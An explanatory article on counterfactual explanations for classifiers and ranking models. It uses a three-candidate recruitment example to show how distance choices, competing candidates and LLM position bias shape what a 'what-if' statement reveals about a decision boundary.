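# Counterfactual explanations for ranking models and how non-expert users read decision boundaries

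## Classifiers, rankings and what-if explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a model's input that would change its output. Someone whose bank has refused a loan might read that a higher income would have secured it. A job applicant might read that one more programming language on the CV would have led to an interview. Dashboards often label such statements "What if?". The researchers who popularized them had lay users in mind, meaning people without training in machine learning. These users may be experts in other fields, as recruiters are in recruitment. How much a lay user can learn from one such statement depends on what the model does with its input.

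### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

The models discussed here take in features, which are items of input about a candidate or a document, such as years of experience or the number of times a word occurs. The model uses these features to compute a single number, called a score. Someone must then choose a rule for turning the score into a decision. The simplest rule is a threshold, where a lender, for example, approves a loan if the score reaches a certain value and refuses it otherwise. A model that sorts its inputs into classes in this way is a classifier.

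*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) carefully distinguishes scores from decisions, which are easy to confuse. A lender may estimate an applicant's probability of default, combine it with the interest rate to calculate an expected profit, and then apply a threshold to that profit. An applicant with a fairly high probability of default can still get the loan if the interest rate is high enough.

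The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model's output switches from one result to another. If a classifier uses only two features, such as experience and expected salary, one can plot every combination as a point on a sheet of paper and shade the points the classifier accepts. The boundary is the edge of the shaded region. The same idea applies to a classifier with forty features, although nobody can draw its boundary.

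A ranking model orders items, usually by sorting their scores. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2021) illustrates this with eight university applicants, each with a school grade and two test results on a scale from 1 to 5. The admissions officer adds up each applicant's three numbers, ranks the applicants from highest total to lowest, and interviews the top four (the top-k, where k is 4). The applicant in fourth place has 10 points and the one in fifth has 8. The applicant with 8 points misses the interview because four others have more, not because the procedure sets a threshold of 9 or 10. Many rankers instead use a formula learned from past examples, but they too set no such threshold. A classifier labels each item independently, whereas an item's place in a ranking depends on all the others, which Zehlike and colleagues call the "one crucial difference" between the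 two tasks. The score an item must exceed to reach a given rank is that rank's cut-off, and it depends on the other items in the list.

### Where the what-if statement came from

The standard form of the counterfactual explanation goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Its opening example is a loan applicant who was turned down with an annual income of £30,000 but would have received an offer with £45,000. In general, a model *f* returned score *p* for an input *x* because certain variables had certain values; if those variables had had other values, "and all other variables had remained constant", it would have returned score *p′*. The explanation gives an alternative input *x′* for which *f*(*x′*) = *p′*. Ideally *x′* differs from *x* as little as possible, and search algorithms exist to find it. Wachter and colleagues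 call *x′* the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals (see Lewis, 1973).

A forerunner in computer science dates from 2014, when David Martens and Foster Provost explained why a classifier put a web page in a given category by finding a set of words whose removal would change the category. Wachter and colleagues call this the closest earlier work but regard it as tied to documents. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, including Provost, reply that this view is mistaken and extend the method to features of any type. Surveys disagree about when the idea began. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, date it to 2017, while Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, say it was introduced in 2014 and became popular in 2017.

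Wachter and colleagues, writing about European data protection law, wanted an explanation that a company could give to a person affected by an automated decision. It should help that person understand the decision, contest it if necessary, and see what to change to get a better result next time. They gave several reasons for thinking that what-if statements suit such readers, who are usually laypeople.

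One advantage of counterfactual explanations is brevity. Neural networks at the time had more than ten million parameters, while human working memory holds about seven items. Even the toy network that Wachter and colleagues built for a demonstration had 941 weights. A counterfactual leaves out these internal details and gives only the minimum information needed to alter the decision, in a form they call "easily digestible".

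Counterfactuals also let a company explain a decision without disclosing its model. Verma and colleagues point out that finding one requires only submitting inputs to the model and reading the outputs. Wachter and colleagues wanted a kind of explanation that companies might provide despite their trade secrets and their worry that applicants will game the system.

The remaining strand is research on how people explain things to one another. Tim Miller, reviewing the social sciences in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), concluded that people ask only for contrastive explanations and that complete ones would be too great a mental burden. A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what the asker expected. In an argument that appears in *Explainable AI* (2017), the philosopher Peter Lipton held that this is often easier than explaining all the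 causes, because one needs to know only the difference between the two cases. Miller thought laypeople may also find such answers more intuitive.

This last strand is weaker than it looks. Some philosophers doubt that causal explanation is always contrastive, including Ruben, cited in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), who adds that older theories can handle the contrast anyway. More important here, a contrastive explanation clarifies the difference between two outcomes, while a counterfactual one gives a small change of input that would lead to another outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns that writers often conflate the two, but concedes that the distinction blurs when only two outcomes are possible. A list of candidates has many possible outcomes, so Miller's evidence supports what-if statements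 about rankings only by analogy. Experiments are needed to establish whether lay users understand such statements.

Feature importance, a popular alternative, lists or weights the features that influenced an output but doesn't show what would change it. A loan applicant who learns that income and loan amount weighed most in a refusal cannot tell whether changing either one, or even both, would reverse the decision. A feature can also have a large weight without affecting the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a case with three features, weighted 10, 6 and 6, in which the decision stays the same without the first because the other two are enough to clear the threshold.

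### Three candidates

A small example makes it possible to check what-if statements by hand. The statements come from a mock recruitment dashboard that Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed to HR managers. The dashboard had no published scoring model behind it, so the formula here is this reference's own illustration, chosen so that all the statements come out true:

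score = 60 + 2 × years of experience − expected salary in thousands of euros

| Rank | Candidate | Experience | Expected salary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muster | 6 years | €47,000 | 60 + 12 − 47 = 25 |
| 2 | Tranh | 9 years | €55,000 | 60 + 18 − 55 = 23 |
| 3 | Çelebi | 2 years | €48,000 | 60 + 4 − 48 = 16 |

Muster falls behind Tranh if he asks for more than €49,000, the salary at which his score equals her 23. Tranh passes Muster if she asks for less than €53,000, the salary at which her score equals his 25. Çelebi comes first with five more years of experience, because seven years and an unchanged salary give 60 + 14 − 48 = 26. Four more years would give 24, enough to pass Tranh but not Muster.

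Çelebi would also come first with two years of experience and an expected salary below €39,000. A dashboard that shows only "five more years" therefore gives just one of many true statements.

Suppose the employer used the same formula as a classifier and invited everyone with a score of at least 20. The decision boundary would be the straight line where expected salary in thousands equals 40 + 2 × years of experience. Çelebi would get an interview with two more years of experience, whatever Muster and Tranh wrote in their applications. In the ranking, both changes that would put Çelebi first depend on Muster's score of 25.

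What-if questions of this sort are now common in research on rankings, though researchers differ in what they vary. Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, vary the item. In their table of fictitious universities, the one in first place would drop to third with four fewer publications in computer systems, and it would take a loss of 17 to push it down to fourth. They read such numbers as a measure of how well an item deserves its place: the top three are nearly equal, and then comes a gap. Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, vary the user instead. They study recommender systems, in which the order of the items depends on what the user has liked or bought before, and they look for the smallest set of past items whose removal would put item C above item T. To ask why T ranks above C is already to ask a counterfactual question, they argue,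 because the asker implicitly means "and not the other way around?". ("Counterfactual learning to rank" is something else despite its name: in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025), for instance, it means training ranking models on logs of users' clicks, which are biased by what those users happened to look at.)

### What a reader can take the statement to mean

Çelebi's line on the dashboard read "Would make 1st place, if + 5 years job experience". A reader can take it as answering at least three different questions.

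The narrowest claim is about what the model would output. If the 2 in Çelebi's record becomes a 7 and the salary stays the same, the formula gives a score of 26. Anyone with access to the model can check this. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that causes are easier to establish inside a computer system than in nature, because one can change the input and watch the output.

Such a claim can be true of a very bad model. Wachter and colleagues stress that counterfactuals describe only the system's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality"; a system might rate people as more trustworthy because they are Capricorns. They trained a toy network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance test and race, using data that tends to produce bias against black students. According to the counterfactual for one black student, who had scored 28 on the test, the predicted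 grade would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. This is absurd as advice, but it is correct about the model and useful because it shows that the prediction depends on race.

A recruiter is more likely to wonder what would happen in this pool of applicants. A score of 26 means first place only while Muster stays at 25 and nobody better applies. If a fourth candidate applies with 27 points, Çelebi's hypothetical score is still 26 but the hypothetical rank falls to second. If Muster withdraws, four more years are enough for Çelebi to rank first. Campbell and Moskovitch explicitly assume that the rest of the data stays fixed when one item changes. They call the result a best-case analysis because changes to the other items would often make a ranking even less stable.

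The formula does not show what would happen if Çelebi actually gained five more years of experience, because that is a causal question about the world. People with more experience tend to ask for more money. If Çelebi's expected salary rose by €2,000 with each year of work, five years would add 10 points for experience and subtract 10 for salary, leaving the score at 16. By then the vacancy would be closed, and the employer might have replaced the model. Verma and colleagues note that a counterfactual guarantees the future result only if the classifier stays the same.

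The gap matters most for recourse, the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Greene and colleagues imagine an applicant who would have got an interview if the CV had included the programming language Python, which the applicant could learn. A counterfactual that mentions a different native language may be just as true of the model, but the applicant cannot change their native language.

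The dashboard's wording can be read as an answer to any of these questions. A recruiter who wants to know how close the contest was needs an answer about the pool. Çelebi, who is wondering whether to wait and apply again, needs a prediction about the world, but the calculation behind the statement doesn't account for how salaries, vacancies or rival candidates will change in five years.

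## Theory: what a counterfactual shows of a decision boundary

Even a true what-if statement about a model reveals little about the rest of it. This is easiest to see with a fixed threshold, so suppose again that the employer invites everyone who scores at least 20. Çelebi, who has two years of experience and expects a salary of €48,000, scores 16.

### Nearest by which distance?

Verma and colleagues write the standard definition as a minimum under a constraint:

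x* = the x′ that minimizes d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the actual input, f gives the model's decision, y′ is the desired decision, and d is the distance used to measure how large a change is. Any x′ that gets the desired decision is a valid counterfactual. The definition gives the valid counterfactual closest to x.

Çelebi needs four more points. Each year of experience adds 2 and each €1,000 off the expected salary adds 1, so either two more years or an expected salary €4,000 lower would be enough. If one year and €1,000 count as equal units, neither change leads to the nearest point on the boundary in straight-line (Euclidean) distance. That point is at 1.6 more years and €800 less, which adds 3.2 + 0.8 = 4 points. It is about 1.8 units away, compared with 2 for the extra years alone and 4 for the lower expected salary alone.

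Treating a year as equal to €1,000 is a choice, and so is using straight-line distance. Another common distance adds up the changes in each feature.

| Distance | Nearest change that gets Çelebi an invitation |
|---|---|
| Euclidean, in years and thousands of euros | +1.6 years and −€800 |
| Euclidean, in years and single euros | +2 years (and a tenth of a cent less) |
| Euclidean, years divided by 3, thousands of euros by 10 | +0.53 years and −€2,940 |
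| Sum of changes, in years and thousands of euros | +2 years |
| Sum of changes, years divided by 3, thousands of euros by 10 | −€4,000 |

The model is the same in every row. In the last row, the extra years count as a change of 2/3 = 0.67 and the salary cut as a change of 4/10 = 0.40, so the counterfactual is the salary cut because it is the smaller change.

Wachter and colleagues recommend a sum of changes as a first choice because it tends to leave most features alone, which makes the result easier to communicate. They divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how far people's values typically lie from the median:

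d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k, summed over all features k

Dividing by 3 and 10 would suit a pool in which experience typically differs from the median by 3 years and expected salary by €10,000. Among the three candidates on the dashboard, the typical differences are 3 years and €1,000. On that scale, the salary cut would count as a change of 4 and the extra years still as 0.67, so the explanation would go back to "two more years". The explanation can therefore depend on which candidates' data are used to set the scale, even when the threshold is fixed.

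The choice of distance also changed the counterfactuals in the experiment with law students. For one black student, the weighted sum gave a counterfactual with a higher test score and race changed to white, and left the grade average at 3.3. With a plain squared Euclidean distance, the search returned a value of −0.3 for race, which the data records as 0 for white and 1 for black. Once the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, the counterfactual changed race to white and raised the grade average to 5.3, with the test score almost unchanged. Grade averages vary over a much smaller range than test scores, so changing them added little to the distance. For another student, the squared Euclidean distance produced a grade average of −1.6.

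Wachter and colleagues do not claim to have found the right distance measure, and philosophers have long disagreed about what makes one possible world closer than another. Verma and colleagues add that the shortest path across a boundary may end at a combination of features unlike anything in the training data, in which case a longer path gives a more believable explanation.

Counterfactual explanations can also be defined without a distance. Fernández-Loría and colleagues replace features with values fixed in advance, such as the average. An explanation is then a set of features whose replacement changes the decision, provided that replacing only some of them would not. The three candidates average 5⅔ years of experience and a salary of €50,000. With average experience, Çelebi would score about 23 and get an invitation, while with the average salary the score would drop to 14. The only explanation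 is therefore that Çelebi's experience is below average, and it does not include the salary cut. The explanation now depends on the choice of replacement values instead of the choice of distance.

### How many boundaries fit one statement

The dashboard's statement "two more years" would also be true if the employer had no scoring formula, just the rule "at least 4 years of experience". But an applicant with 3 years of experience and an expected salary of €40,000 would fail this rule, while the scoring model gives that applicant 60 + 6 − 40 = 26 points and an invitation. An applicant with 4 years who asks for €60,000 would pass the rule but scores only 8 points under the model.

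Under the scoring model, 4 years is the minimum only for people who ask for €48,000. It is 2 years for those who ask for €44,000 and 6 for those who ask for €52,000. A threshold for one feature shows where the decision flips when every other feature is held at one person's values. A recruiter who applies Çelebi's "4 years" to the next CV may therefore be using the wrong minimum, because that applicant may ask for a different salary.

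In the scoring model, the minimum shifts steadily with salary, but when features interact, a change that alters the outcome in one case may leave it the same in another. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use a toy classifier that picks an outing for a friend from the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading, but would have picked the mountains if she had liked skiing. On a mild day, it picks the cinema whether she likes reading or skiing.

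Readers also tend to assume that a model is monotone, meaning that increasing a favorable feature never worsens the outcome. If the employer's classifier rejected people with more than ten years of experience as overqualified, the counterfactual "two more years" would still be correct for Çelebi, but nine more years would lead to another rejection.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of these worries in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with the set of all models that a reader considers possible. The model's decision about one person eliminates some of them, and the explanation may eliminate more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of decisions on a random sample of other inputs than the models that were possible before the explanation. An ordinary counterfactual, with no guarantee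 that it is the nearest, is completely uninformative if the reader starts with all continuous functions, or with all decision trees of any depth. This is because, for any finite sample of other people and any pattern of decisions about them, some model in the set fits both the pattern and the counterfactual. Adding explanations for any finite number of people does not help.

Counterfactuals become informative if the reader knows that the model is a decision tree of limited depth, or sees the counterfactual's score and knows how fast scores can change. For example, Çelebi would score 26 with seven years of experience. A reader who knows that a year changes the score by at most 2 points and €1,000 changes it by at most 1 can conclude that anyone within two years and €2,000 of that hypothetical Çelebi scores at least 20.

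Knowing that a counterfactual is the nearest one also helps, because every closer point must then get the original decision. For example, if 4 years and €48,000 were the nearest successful point by the first row's distance, the employer could not be using the scoring model, which also accepts the nearer point of 3.6 years and €47,200. Verma and colleagues list methods that guarantee the nearest counterfactual, though only for models with a linear or piecewise linear structure. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that practical programs never offer this guarantee because they search by rules of thumb.

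The theorem's standard is demanding because it counts only what a reader can exclude with certainty. Conclusions that are merely probable remain for later work. Few recruiters would treat every continuous function as a real possibility. If they know that more experience and lower salary demands never count against anyone, they can conclude from "two more years" that everyone with at least 4 years of experience who asks for at most €48,000 will be invited. But they have to learn how experience and salary demands count from a source other than the statement.

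A second counterfactual, "€4,000 less", eliminates the rule about 4 years, under which salary makes no difference. If the reader knows that the boundary is a straight line, the two counterfactuals determine it completely, because only one line passes through both points. With forty features, it would take forty such points. For a reader who doesn't know that the boundary is straight, the employer's rule could just as well be "at least 4 years or at most €44,000". That rule fits both counterfactuals, but it rejects someone with 3 years who asks for €46,000. Under the scoring model, the same person gets exactly 20 points and is invited.

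### Why an important feature can be missing

Greene and colleagues also rank the features by importance for the applicant who needed Python on the CV to get an interview. They use SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's score among the features, and Python ranks below several others. Yet changing those other features might not get the applicant an interview. Greene and colleagues say the two methods differ because the counterfactual explains the decision, while SHAP explains the score.

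Çelebi's case shows that the most important feature need not be the one a counterfactual changes. When a model adds up separate contributions, as the scoring formula does, a feature's SHAP weight is its contribution minus the average contribution. Compared with the average of the three candidates, Çelebi's experience takes about 7.3 points off the score and the modest salary demand adds 2. Experience is therefore the more important feature, but the counterfactual in the last row of the table only lowers the salary demand, which already counted in Çelebi's favour. The two differ because SHAP weights compare a candidate with the average, while a counterfactual is the smallest change that lifts the score over the threshold. Similarly, a degree that the Python applicant already holds could rank as the most important feature and still give the applicant no way to get an interview.

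Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that computing importance for the decision itself, instead of the score, does not fix this. One of their classifiers accepts an applicant who has feature A or feature B, and another accepts only an applicant who has both. For an applicant with both features, SHAP assigns each a weight of 0.5 under either classifier. The counterfactuals differ, because the applicant would have to lose both features to change the first classifier's decision, while losing either one would change the second's. Wachter and colleagues describe an old expert system that works like the second classifier. It recommends a tax cut when inflation is high and there is a trade deficit, and they restate its explanation as two counterfactuals, one with lower inflation and one with no deficit.

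A feature that does not appear in a counterfactual may still have affected the decision, and Wachter and colleagues warn against using its absence to conclude that a model does not discriminate. In their example, the same network graded all the students, but the counterfactuals changed race for the black students and only the test score for the white students.

### What an explainer can guarantee

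Amgoud and Cooper study whether a better method could give every reader a statement that holds beyond the single case, for classifiers whose features take a finite number of values. They set out nine axioms, or properties one might want of an explainer, which is any procedure that takes a classifier and an input and returns counterfactual explanations. *Success* requires at least one explanation for every input. *Novelty* requires an explanation to contain only values that the input lacks. *Weak Validity* requires that putting those values into the input changes the decision. *Strong Validity* requires that every input with those values, whatever its other features, gets a decision different from the original one.

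Seven combinations of axioms are impossible to satisfy, including Success, Novelty and Strong Validity together. These three conflict if, for example, an employer invites only applicants who hold exactly one of two certificates. An applicant with neither would be invited after adding either one, but some people who hold that certificate also hold the other and are rejected. Adding both would also lead to rejection. So no set of new values works for everyone who has them.

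Any selection of axioms is possible, apart from these seven conflicts and some cases where one axiom implies another. Amgoud and Cooper derive five families of explanations.

| Family | What the explanation guarantees | Exists for every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Any input that lacks one of these values gets a different decision | No |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Changing exactly these values of this input, to anything else, changes its decision | No |
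| Global sufficient reason | Any input with these values gets a different decision | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Any input with these values gets a different decision, and this input has none of them yet | No |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Putting these new values into this input changes its decision | Yes |

Nearly all existing explainers, including those that look for the nearest counterfactual, belong to the last family. This family can always provide an explanation, but the explanation is guaranteed to hold for only one person. For example, "two more years" works for Çelebi, who asks for €48,000, but fails for someone who asks for €60,000. The scoring model does allow the stronger statement that anyone who asks for €40,000 gets an invitation, because even an applicant with no experience scores 20 at that salary. Çelebi would then have to ask for €8,000 less instead of €4,000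 less.

Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons, where they exist, would suit people best because they are shorter and fewer. They infer this from psychological research on people's preference for concise explanations and did not test the claim on readers.

### When one statement is enough

Çelebi may not care about the rest of the boundary. Knowing one point on the other side is enough to get an invitation from this model, and "€4,000 less" gives that point. Wachter and colleagues defend the brevity of counterfactuals for this reason. They concede that a single counterfactual may be useless if it names something the person cannot change, and they recommend offering several.

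People can also contest a decision without a full picture of the model. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that to support a demand that a decision be revoked, a counterfactual must provide enough evidence to trigger a review, which is less than it would take to overturn the decision. In their example, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, the smallest change that would have altered the decision. He would also have got it if he had been white. They argue that he may rely on the second counterfactual even though it isn't the nearest, because race is not an admissible reason and any measure of "nearest" is open to dispute.

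Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) are more doubtful in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose a counterfactual shows that someone almost identical to a rejected applicant would have got the loan. If similar people deserve similar decisions, one of the two decisions is wrong. But the wrong one might be the hypothetical approval, so the counterfactual doesn't give the applicant sufficient grounds for a reversal. Freiesleben et al. would accept evidence that the data about the person is incorrect, that the model ignores relevant facts, or that equally good models disagree about the case.

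This objection does not defeat Kenji's. Freiesleben and colleagues consider whether a prediction is wrong by the decision maker's own standards and explicitly set aside challenges to those standards, but Kenji objects to the use of race at all. They also ask what would justify reversing a decision, whereas Kenji asks for a review. Their point holds for complaints about accuracy, and Huang and Grote's own example of Aisha, a mortgage applicant, partly supports it. A bank rejects her because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. A counterfactual that included the required ratio would expose the mistake, since she could work out that she already meets it. But the bank might show her a different counterfactual, and letting her check its records would be simpler.

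The right counterfactual can be hard to find. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking each feature separately would miss this. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to try, and a company that chooses which counterfactuals to show can leave out the awkward ones. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model their own what-if questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. They accept a limit on the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it.

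## Theory: how competitors set the boundary in a ranking

The employer in the last section invited everyone with at least 20 points, so Çelebi's boundary stayed in place whatever the other candidates did. If the employer sorts the candidates instead, their scores take over the role of the 20. An item reaches rank r or better only if

f(x′) > c_r

where f(x′) is the item's new score and c_r, the cut-off, is the r-th highest score among the other items. A tie is not enough. Muster has 25 points and Tranh has 23, so Çelebi needs more than 25 for first place and more than 23 for second. The cut-off also depends on who is asking, because nobody competes with themselves. Muster keeps first place as long as he has more than Tranh's 23.

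On a plot of experience against expected salary, Çelebi's boundary for first place is the line where salary in thousands equals 35 + 2 × years of experience. Each point added to the cut-off lowers the line by €1,000. The slope stays the same because a year of experience is always worth €2,000 of salary in the formula. A reader who knows this rate can still use it when the pool changes, but would have to recalculate a counterfactual such as "five more years".

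### Four changes to the pool

| Change to the pool | Best rival score | Extra years Çelebi needs for first place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5 |
| A new applicant scores 27 | 27 | 6 |
| Muster withdraws | 23 | 4 |
| Muster and Tranh both ask for €3,000 less | 28 | 7 |
| Only Tranh asks for €3,000 less | 26 | 6 |

The last two rows concern Tranh's what-if statement that she passes Muster if she asks for less than €53,000. If she alone drops to €52,000, she scores 26 and takes first place. If Muster also asks for €3,000 less, he scores 28, and she stays second although she has met her condition. The statement is true only if Muster's application stays the same.

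Most changes to a pool have no such effect. A new applicant with 10 points, for example, would not change any number in the table. When a model scores each application separately, only the best rival score affects Çelebi's chance of first place.

### When many people follow the same advice

The assumption that everyone else stays the same is least plausible when many people receive what-if statements and act on them. In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 applicants competing for 10 places in each of 50 rounds. Winners left, 8 to 12 newcomers arrived each round, and losers learned what would have raised them to that round's lowest winning score. The researchers then counted how many of those who reached that score won a place in the next round.

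In one version, each loser either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. The cut-off barely moved, yet the advice grew less reliable over time. When about half the losers followed it and at least nine newcomers arrived per round, almost none of the followers succeeded, because they had all aimed at the same score and more people tied on it than there were places left. In another version, people could overshoot or fall short. The cut-off then fell whenever fewer newcomers arrived than there were places. A falling cut-off makes the advice safe to follow, but those who follow it do more than they need to.

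Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, found much the same with data on income and credit. In the standard set-up, the top 40% get a place, the scoring model never changes, and rejected people can improve their features within a fixed budget. When everyone who could reach the old cut-off did so, their effort did not significantly raise the share of rejected people who got in. Aiming above the old cut-off worked better but took more effort. With 40 places for 100 people, at most 40 of the 60 who were rejected can get in next time, and only if every earlier winner loses out. Jabbari assumes that earlier winners do nothing to defend their places, but Muster lowered his salary. People who follow a counterfactual explanation could therefore do worse in practice than in Jabbari's results.

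Advice helps each follower more when fewer people take it. With German credit data and recommendations that allowed for competition, 31.2% of the rejected people got in when all recipients acted and 20.9% when half did, so halving the number who acted reduced acceptances by only about a third. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, a 2025 paper, extends the problem to recommendations that are meant to secure a place within a set number of rounds, although the cut-off changes in each round.

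### Passing a rival or reaching a place

What-if statements about a ranking can answer several questions, which differ in the score that the item has to beat.

| Question | Condition | Answer in the original pool |
|---|---|---|
| What would put Çelebi above Tranh? | More than Tranh's score | 4 more years |
| What would put Çelebi in the top two? | More than the second-highest rival score | 4 more years |
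| What would put Çelebi first? | More than the highest rival score | 5 more years |
| What would push Muster out of the top two? | Less than the second-highest rival score | An expected salary above €56,000 |

Research on recommender systems and search engines uses all of these. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) looks for the smallest change that takes an item out of the top K, which happens when its score falls below that of item K+1. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) focuses on first place and compares an item with the highest-ranked other item. *CREDENCE* (2023), a tool for document search, finds edits that push a document below a chosen rank and query changes that move the document up.

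In the original pool, four more years would put Çelebi above Tranh and in the top two. If the applicant with 27 points joins, four more years would still put Çelebi above Tranh, but only in third place. A new applicant can therefore make a statement about a place false, but a statement about a named rival holds as long as that rival's application stays the same.

A comparison with a named rival can also include the reasons on both sides. In *Evaluative Item-Contrastive Explanations in Rankings*, Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2023) argue that an explanation of why one candidate ranks above another should include the points on which the lower candidate is better. They worry that listing only the higher candidate's advantages would reinforce the bias that the higher position already creates. Muster, for example, gains 8 points over Tranh by asking for €8,000 less, while she gains 6 over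 him for her three extra years. Seeing both advantages lets a recruiter disagree with the weights, though it doesn't give Tranh a way to overtake Muster.

All these conditions compare scores, so lowering an item's score isn't enough if the same change also lowers the other items' scores. This can happen when the change is made to the user or the query rather than to an item. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) therefore rejects a definition that only requires the score to fall below a threshold. If the employer took 10 points off every candidate, all three would drop below 20 but their order would stay the same.

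### Rankers without a fixed score for each item

So far, every application has had its own score. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, calls this pointwise ranking. In pairwise ranking, the model compares two candidates at a time, and in listwise ranking it orders the whole list at once. Large language models (LLMs) can rank in any of these three ways. In *ConFit v3* (2026), for instance, a model that needs less computation finds 20 promising résumés for a job advert, and an LLM then reorders them.

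Some listwise rankers write out the full order. Others generate a single token, a small unit of text, and sort the items by the model's output values for their labels, as *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) explains. The model computes these score-like values after reading the whole list, so Çelebi's value can change when only Muster's CV changes.

The pool can then affect more than the cut-off. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked two older LLMs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose a nurse. Candidate A had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while candidate B had six and three. Candidate C had two and five, making C worse than A in both respects. Adding a candidate like C made the models more likely to choose A over B. Averaged over candidate orders,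 the effect appeared in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five of the six for GPT-4. If a model scores each candidate separately and sorts the scores, adding C cannot change how A ranks against B.

The order of the candidates in the input also affects the ranking. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three small LLMs the same lists of films or books in 20 different orders. With 25 items and no correction for position, two runs on the same list disagreed on average about the order of 15% to 21% of the pairs. The single ranking that best fitted all 20 runs still contradicted 10% to 14% of the models' pairwise preferences. Having the model choose the best item, removing it, reshuffling the rest and repeating reduced the disagreement to between 8% and 12%, but took 25 runs instead of one.

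*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four LLMs on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found that the order of presentation significantly affected which of two candidates a model picked. Small models sorting films had the same problem, but they are weak evidence about recruitment.

To get a counterfactual from a listwise ranker, someone edits an input and runs the ranker again. For example, they could add five years of experience to Çelebi's CV, submit the applications in the same order, and check Çelebi's new rank. The result holds for that list in that order. Because shuffling alone can change Çelebi's rank, a more reliable test would shuffle the list many times with the old CV and with the new one, and report how often Çelebi comes first with each. The edited CV could also reverse the order of Muster and Tranh, so there may be no single cut-off to report.

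### Local stability

A what-if statement gives one change that would move an item. Campbell and Moskovitch instead measure the share of plausible changes that would leave the item near its current rank. They call this share the item's local stability. The method only requires rerunning the ranker on altered data, so it also works for rankers without scores.

A refinement is a change to the numerical features of one item. Lakefront University, the department in first place, has 44 publications in AI and 36 in systems. A refinement that removes 10 AI publications and 5 systems publications lowers its score from 39.2 to 32.9 and drops it to third. The user sets a tolerance, which is the number of places an item may move before the move counts as significant. This refinement is stable with a tolerance of two places and unstable with a tolerance of one.

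One refinement contains another if it changes every feature by at least as much, whether up or down. The stable zone consists of all refinements that do not contain an unstable one. This definition doesn't require deciding how many AI publications equal one in systems, so it avoids the choice of distance measure that determined Çelebi's nearest counterfactual. The user still has to set a range of reasonable changes, for example up to 5 publications in AI and 3 in systems either way. Local stability is the share of this range that lies in the stable zone. A value of 1 means that no reasonable change moves the item by more than the tolerance.

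For the three candidates, suppose that experience could be wrong by up to one year and expected salary by up to €3,000, and that the tolerance is zero. Muster leads Tranh by 2 points. Plotting the size of the change in years (0 to 1) against the size of the change in salary (0 to 3, in thousands of euros) gives a rectangle with an area of 3. The changes too small to lower Muster's score by 2 points form a triangle with an area of 1, so his local stability is 1/3. With a tolerance of one place, it rises to 1, because he can lose at most 5 points and Çelebi is 9 behind. Tranh has the same two values. Çelebi has a stability of 1 even with zero tolerance, because the largest possible gain, 5 points, would not close the 7-point gap to Tranh.

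These values depend on the range as well as the scores. If salaries could be wrong by €6,000, Muster's stability with zero tolerance would fall to 1/6.

Muster and Tranh form what Campbell and Moskovitch call a dense region, a group of items so close together that small changes can reorder them. The ten universities in Campbell and Moskovitch's ranking fall into three such groups, at ranks 1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 10. Lakefront scores 39.2, the next two universities score 37.9 and 36.7, and the fourth scores only 25.4, so Lakefront would fall to third place much more easily than to fourth. A student with offers from the universities ranked 4 to 7 could reasonably treat them as equal and choose by location.

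Items with similar scores can have very different features. In another of Campbell and Moskovitch's examples, the score is the sum of two features. One item has values of 9.71 and 0.86, for a total of 10.57, and another has 1.38 and 9.15, for a total of 10.53. Grouping items by their features would separate these two. Campbell and Moskovitch instead calculate an item's stability at tolerances of zero, one, two places and so on, and look for the first large jump. Muster's stability jumps from 1/3 to 1 at a tolerance of one place, which is just enough to include Tranh.

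### Why the exact calculation is hard

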